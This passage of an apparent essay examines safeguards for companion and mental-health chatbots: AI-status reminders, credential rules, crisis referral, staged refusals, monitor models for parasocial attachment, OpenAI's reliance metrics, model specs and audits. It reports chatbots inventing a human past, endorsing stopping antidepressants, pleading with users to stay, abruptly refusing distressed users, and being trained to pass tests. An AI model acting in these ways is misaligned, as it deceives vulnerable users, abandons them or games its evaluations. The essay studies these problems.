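Reminders that the chatbot is an AI are the easiest safeguard to build. The app can display them, or the chatbot can state them, at the start of a conversation or at intervals. The American Psychological Association wants developers to disclose this clearly and persistently. An opinion article in Undark (2025) recommends frequent reminders during the conversation instead of a single notice, and New York already requires one every three hours. The reminders are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by keeping them aware that it feels nothing.

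Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, doubt that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot protects them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that knowing a companion is a machine doesn't prevent attachment and may encourage it, because people confide more readily in something that won't judge them, and confiding tends to make them feel closer.

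Reminders may also hurt people who are sad that the chatbot supporting them isn't human, because they bring this up just when the person has turned to it for comfort. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This person already knew the companion was an AI, so a reminder would only have added to the sadness. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could strengthen a suicidal user's wish to join the companion in its own reality, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

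There is very little evidence for that last fear, and an opinion paper can't show how often reminders do harm. But the case for reminders is also weak. Ben-Zion himself notes that people have measurable physical reactions to computer-generated avatars that look sad or afraid, even though they know the emotion is artificial.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are most useful to people who are unsure what they are talking to, and a clear notice at the start would help most of them. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect dependence. A companion app could randomly assign some users to regular reminders and others to a notice at the start only, then compare how lonely they were and how often they saw other people several months later.

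### Refusing to claim credentials or a human past

Developers can train a model to deny holding a licence, or use software to check its replies for claims to hold one. The American Psychological Association wants developers to stop any AI from posing as a licensed professional or inventing credentials. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* reports that Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert think chatbots should not impersonate therapists at all, should state that they are not approved medical tools, and should give only basic, non-medical information.

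A ban on false credentials deprives patients of nothing useful, but it can fail if developers implement it crudely, as Meta's scripted denials on Instagram did. The limit to non-medical information does more harm because a strict version would stop a chatbot from warning a patient that suddenly quitting an antidepressant can cause withdrawal, which was the best advice that Character.AI's therapist characters gave.

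False claims of experience get less attention in these proposals. The American Psychological Association comes closest to addressing them by asking policymakers to limit features that misrepresent a chatbot's emotional capacity. Developers could apply the same rule to an invented personal history as to an invented licence. A character could still have a dead wife within a story. But a user who has just described her own prescription or bereavement is probably asking sincerely, so a model could drop the character when a user shares such details.

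### Answering "Have you ever lost someone?"

Suppose a man has been writing to a general chatbot since his brother died in March. He has mentioned that Sundays are the worst because his brother used to ring then. One night he asks, "Have you ever lost someone?"

If a grieving man asks a chatbot whether it has ever lost someone, it might falsely reply, "Yes, my sister, four years ago. I left my grief group because nobody there understood." This might comfort him more than any other reply, at least that night. But it also gives him evidence against grief groups from a mourner who doesn't exist. If he asks the sister's name, the chatbot will have to invent one or admit that it lied.

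A cold reply might be, "I am an AI and have no personal experiences. If you are in distress, please contact a mental health professional." This is all true, but people usually ask this question because they want company in their grief. A disclaimer and a referral treat his grief for his brother as a symptom, and he may decide he shouldn't have mentioned it.

An honest and warm reply might be: "No. I'm an AI, so I've never had anyone to lose. You said Sundays are the worst because that was when he rang. What did the two of you talk about? And is there someone else who misses him, who you could ring this Sunday?" What the chatbot tells the user about itself is true. It shows warmth by remembering what he wrote and asking about his brother, which doesn't require it to have feelings. It also encourages him to talk to someone who knew his brother.

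This reply has risks too. "No" may sadden him, though he chose when to ask, unlike someone interrupted by a timed notice. The reply may also make him more attached, because people feel understood when a chatbot remembers details. And if the company trained its model on grieving users' ratings, the model could well learn to give the false reply instead. Researchers could test the three replies on bereaved volunteers who had agreed beforehand that some might be untrue. They should ask how comforting each reply was and whether the volunteer now felt less inclined to join a grief group.

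### Limits on intimacy, human-like features and memory

Ben-Zion would not let chatbots simulate romantic intimacy. The American Psychological Association asks developers to make chatbots that seem less human, limit flattery, encourage breaks and never talk users out of real-life conversations. *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools*, from the British counselling body NCPS, calls for sessions with clear openings and closings, so that users have time away to practise what they have learned.

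The best evidence on these limits comes from a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The New York Times reports that voice mode made no difference, which surprised the researchers. If a human-sounding voice has no measurable effect, removing other human-like features may not do much either, though the study lasted only a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That gives some support to breaks and fixed sessions, but people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more, in which case shorter chats would not address the underlying problem.

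Chatbot memory is harder to judge. The American Psychological Association wants to limit it, because a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation creates the illusion of a continuous relationship. But a chatbot that forgets can't tell that a user has asked for the same reassurance every night for two weeks, or that she mentioned on Tuesday that she was saving up pills. It also couldn't give the warm reply about the brother's Sunday calls if the man had mentioned them in an earlier chat. NCPS proposes that users opt in to memory and control it. This seems a fair compromise, though the people most likely to become dependent are probably also the most likely to opt in.

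How a company introduces a limit matters as much as the limit itself. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes a sanction that was meant to protect children but harmed chatbot users who were already vulnerable to mental and relational crises. Users may feel that a partner has left them if a chatbot stops offering romance overnight, whereas hardly any are disappointed when a chatbot that never offered it refuses. Companies could apply new limits to new users immediately and give existing users notice.

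### Detecting distress and referring people to help

A chatbot can look for signs of crisis in what the user writes and change its behaviour when it finds them. The American Psychological Association wants every app to respond with contact details for services run by humans, such as the American crisis line 988. The article in Undark goes further and recommends that the chatbot stop mirroring delusions, connect the user live to a local crisis line, clinic or licensed professional, and keep a record that auditors can inspect.

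OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It has since announced a feature that would notify someone the user has chosen if the user may need more support.

OpenAI acknowledges that its detection, like the monitoring that China requires, produces some false alarms. Guardrails also tend to weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI tested this with a set of difficult long conversations and estimates that its models remained more than 95% reliable in them. That figure appears in its discussion of suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't show that the models would keep resisting a more gradual shift, such as the one in which a Character.AI therapist character came to endorse stopping an antidepressant.

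Referring lonely users to ordinary people may be more useful than it seems. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year college students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" or a randomly chosen student. Loneliness fell among those paired with a student but not among those paired with the chatbot. Many lonely users have no friend to call, but this study suggests that even a stranger could help. A companion app could offer to introduce its many lonely users to each other, though it would also have to protect them from users who might harm them.

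### When a safety message feels like abandonment

A chatbot that has been sympathetic for an hour may suddenly print a scripted warning and stop. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a user on the social platform Rednote who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, leaving the user distressed and isolated. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without a transition, because the client may feel abandoned. A person with nobody else to talk to may feel the same way when a chatbot stops, and may then be less willing to ask for help anywhere.

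Ni and Yang propose that chatbots refuse in stages:

1. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules.
2. If the conversation becomes risky, it slows down and acknowledges what the user feels.
3. It explains in plain language which limit she has reached.
4. It offers her two to four safe options, such as a breathing exercise, a message to someone she trusts or a call to a helpline.
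5. It makes clear that the limit comes from its design and not from anything she did, and plans the next step with her.

This design is sensible, but it is only a hypothesis. Ni and Yang offer no trial, and their evidence is mostly user reports and an analogy with therapy. Someone in immediate danger also needs the helpline's number in the first message, before any discussion of how the limit feels to her.

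Some of the sample wording would create new problems. The chatbot talks about what is "safe for both of us", although nothing in the conversation can endanger it, and it ends by looking forward to what the two of them will do when the user comes back. A company's message meant to prevent abandonment could strengthen the attachment. The sentence "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you" is much better because it is kind and true.

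### A second model that checks the conversation

Another safeguard uses a separate language model to check the conversation for signs of unhealthy attachment and intervene if it finds any. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a simple version aimed at parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character.

In one study, researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write 30 conversations of twenty messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot; in another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but no such relationship formed; and the remaining ten were ordinary. After each message, the researchers gave the whole conversation so far to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it five times whether the relationship was parasocial, because a model's answers vary. They compared three rules for how many "yes"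 answers should block the conversation.

| "Yes" answers needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic ones blocked | Ordinary ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest rule made no mistakes and caught every parasocial conversation within the first three messages. But the test included only 20 harmless conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. The test was probably also too easy, because the same family of models wrote and judged the conversations. According to the paper, parasocial cues often emerge gradually, so conversations that reveal an attachment by the third message are unlikely to be typical. Asking the model five times reduces random errors but can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

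The looser rules mainly stopped sycophantic conversations. The researchers count these interruptions as errors, though interrupting a chatbot that flatters someone may not be bad for the user. A more practical problem is that the method processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest trying smaller models as checkers.

The researchers also considered only in principle what the system should do after it detects that a user has become attached to the chatbot. One of the invented users opened by telling the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now." Blocking the conversation at that point would cut off a person who trusts nobody else. Rewording the chatbot's reply to encourage her to check things with other people seems much better, but the researchers didn't test it.

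*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports on SHIELD, a supervisory system that uses existing language models. It reduced inappropriate behaviour by 50% to 79% and preserved 95% of appropriate exchanges. Users who chat all day would notice the loss of the other 5%, since someone with 60 appropriate exchanges would have three disrupted. The researchers call SHIELD a proof of concept and say it needs real-world validation.

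Any system that looks at one conversation at a time will miss some dependence. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* talked several times with a character called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and came to rely on it for guidance. Each conversation could look like a reasonable request for advice. A system would have to compare conversations over weeks to notice the dependence, which requires the kind of memory that the American Psychological Association wants to limit.

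### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

OpenAI's October 2025 report gives the most detailed figures from any developer. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculates that this share of users is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimate could change a lot as its methods improve, and some of the flagged users will have no problem.

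OpenAI then tested how an updated GPT-5 replied to such users. An automated grader judged that 97% of the new model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies fell by about 80% in real use. Mental health clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

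The clinicians found a noticeably smaller improvement than the automated test, where a rise from 50% to 97% means that failures fell by 94%. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement. The two tests may have used different conversations, so their results are only roughly comparable. But OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so the automated score probably reflects in part how well the model has learned OpenAI's own definition.

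Across the three areas that OpenAI tested, the clinicians agreed with each other about a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Guessing at random between two equally common verdicts would have produced agreement half the time. A score of 97% therefore can't mean that 97% of replies were right, because the clinicians didn't always agree on which replies were right.

OpenAI's sample reply shows why they might disagree. A user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The model says it is glad they enjoy their conversations, and that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace those things. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question to find out what is going wrong with the user's friendships. But the model also claims to be glad, promises to be there at any time, and gives the user a reason to keep typing.

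OpenAI also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models and published baseline results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The change to standard testing may matter more than the scores, which describe a model OpenAI has since replaced.

### The developers' rules for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the new version, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,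 choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to their circumstances and following professional norms.

These values can conflict when a user says that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to her friends. Continuing the conversation does what she asks but may leave her lonelier. According to passages in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may raise things she has overlooked and help her reflect, but should not treat its own prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. So it could point out that she hasn't mentioned her friends for a month, but it shouldn't refuse to talk to her for her own good. This respects her as an adult, but a very dependent user can keep ignoring the advice.

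Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed passages about kindness and loving humanity, treating them as only matters of style. For a grieving user, kindness is more than style. But the new definition of care describes what the model should do, so a model can meet it without claiming to have feelings.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and less on rules. It allows Claude to support someone who depends on it emotionally while showing that it cares about her having other support, and it forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. This would rule out the worst deceptions. However, a model that shows it cares is still simulating empathy, so its advice to see other people is persuasive partly because of the user's bond with the machine.

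Publishing such rules doesn't ensure that models follow them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an earlier OpenAI essay, acknowledges that a model's behaviour comes partly from design decisions and partly from how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. Constantin adds that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model may therefore be able to switch off some of these defaults.

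### Clinical oversight and audits

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on its approach. This was clinical oversight, but OpenAI chose what to measure and publish. The American Psychological Association wants independent auditors to check the safety, effectiveness, bias and data security of any model intended for wellness or mental health support before its release. It also wants people to keep reviewing a representative sample of conversations after release. These recommendations cover only models intended for such support, which leaves out the general chatbots where most people seek it.

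A representative sample is also a poor way to find rare problems. If 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, 10,000 randomly chosen messages would contain about three. Auditors would find far more by concentrating on the heaviest users and the longest conversations. Those conversations are also the most intimate, so auditors should ask users for permission, and the users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

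Auditors also need to measure how chatbots affect their users. OpenAI's tests and SHIELD's benchmark score only a chatbot's replies, so a chatbot could pass both while its users became more dependent. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) offers a questionnaire on users' fear of losing the connection with the AI, guilt about neglecting it and wish to comfort it when it seems upset. The item on guilt could show whether a companion chatbot's pleas to stay affect regular users, which short experiments with people new to the chatbot could not.

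A high score on this questionnaire shows attachment, which isn't necessarily harmful. Auditors should therefore add the questions that the Therabot trial left out, such as whether users see less of their friends. Duffourc and her colleagues want simple, openly available tools for testing chatbots continuously. Outsiders could use open tests to check a company's claims, but the company could also train its model to pass them, so auditors would need to keep some test conversations secret.
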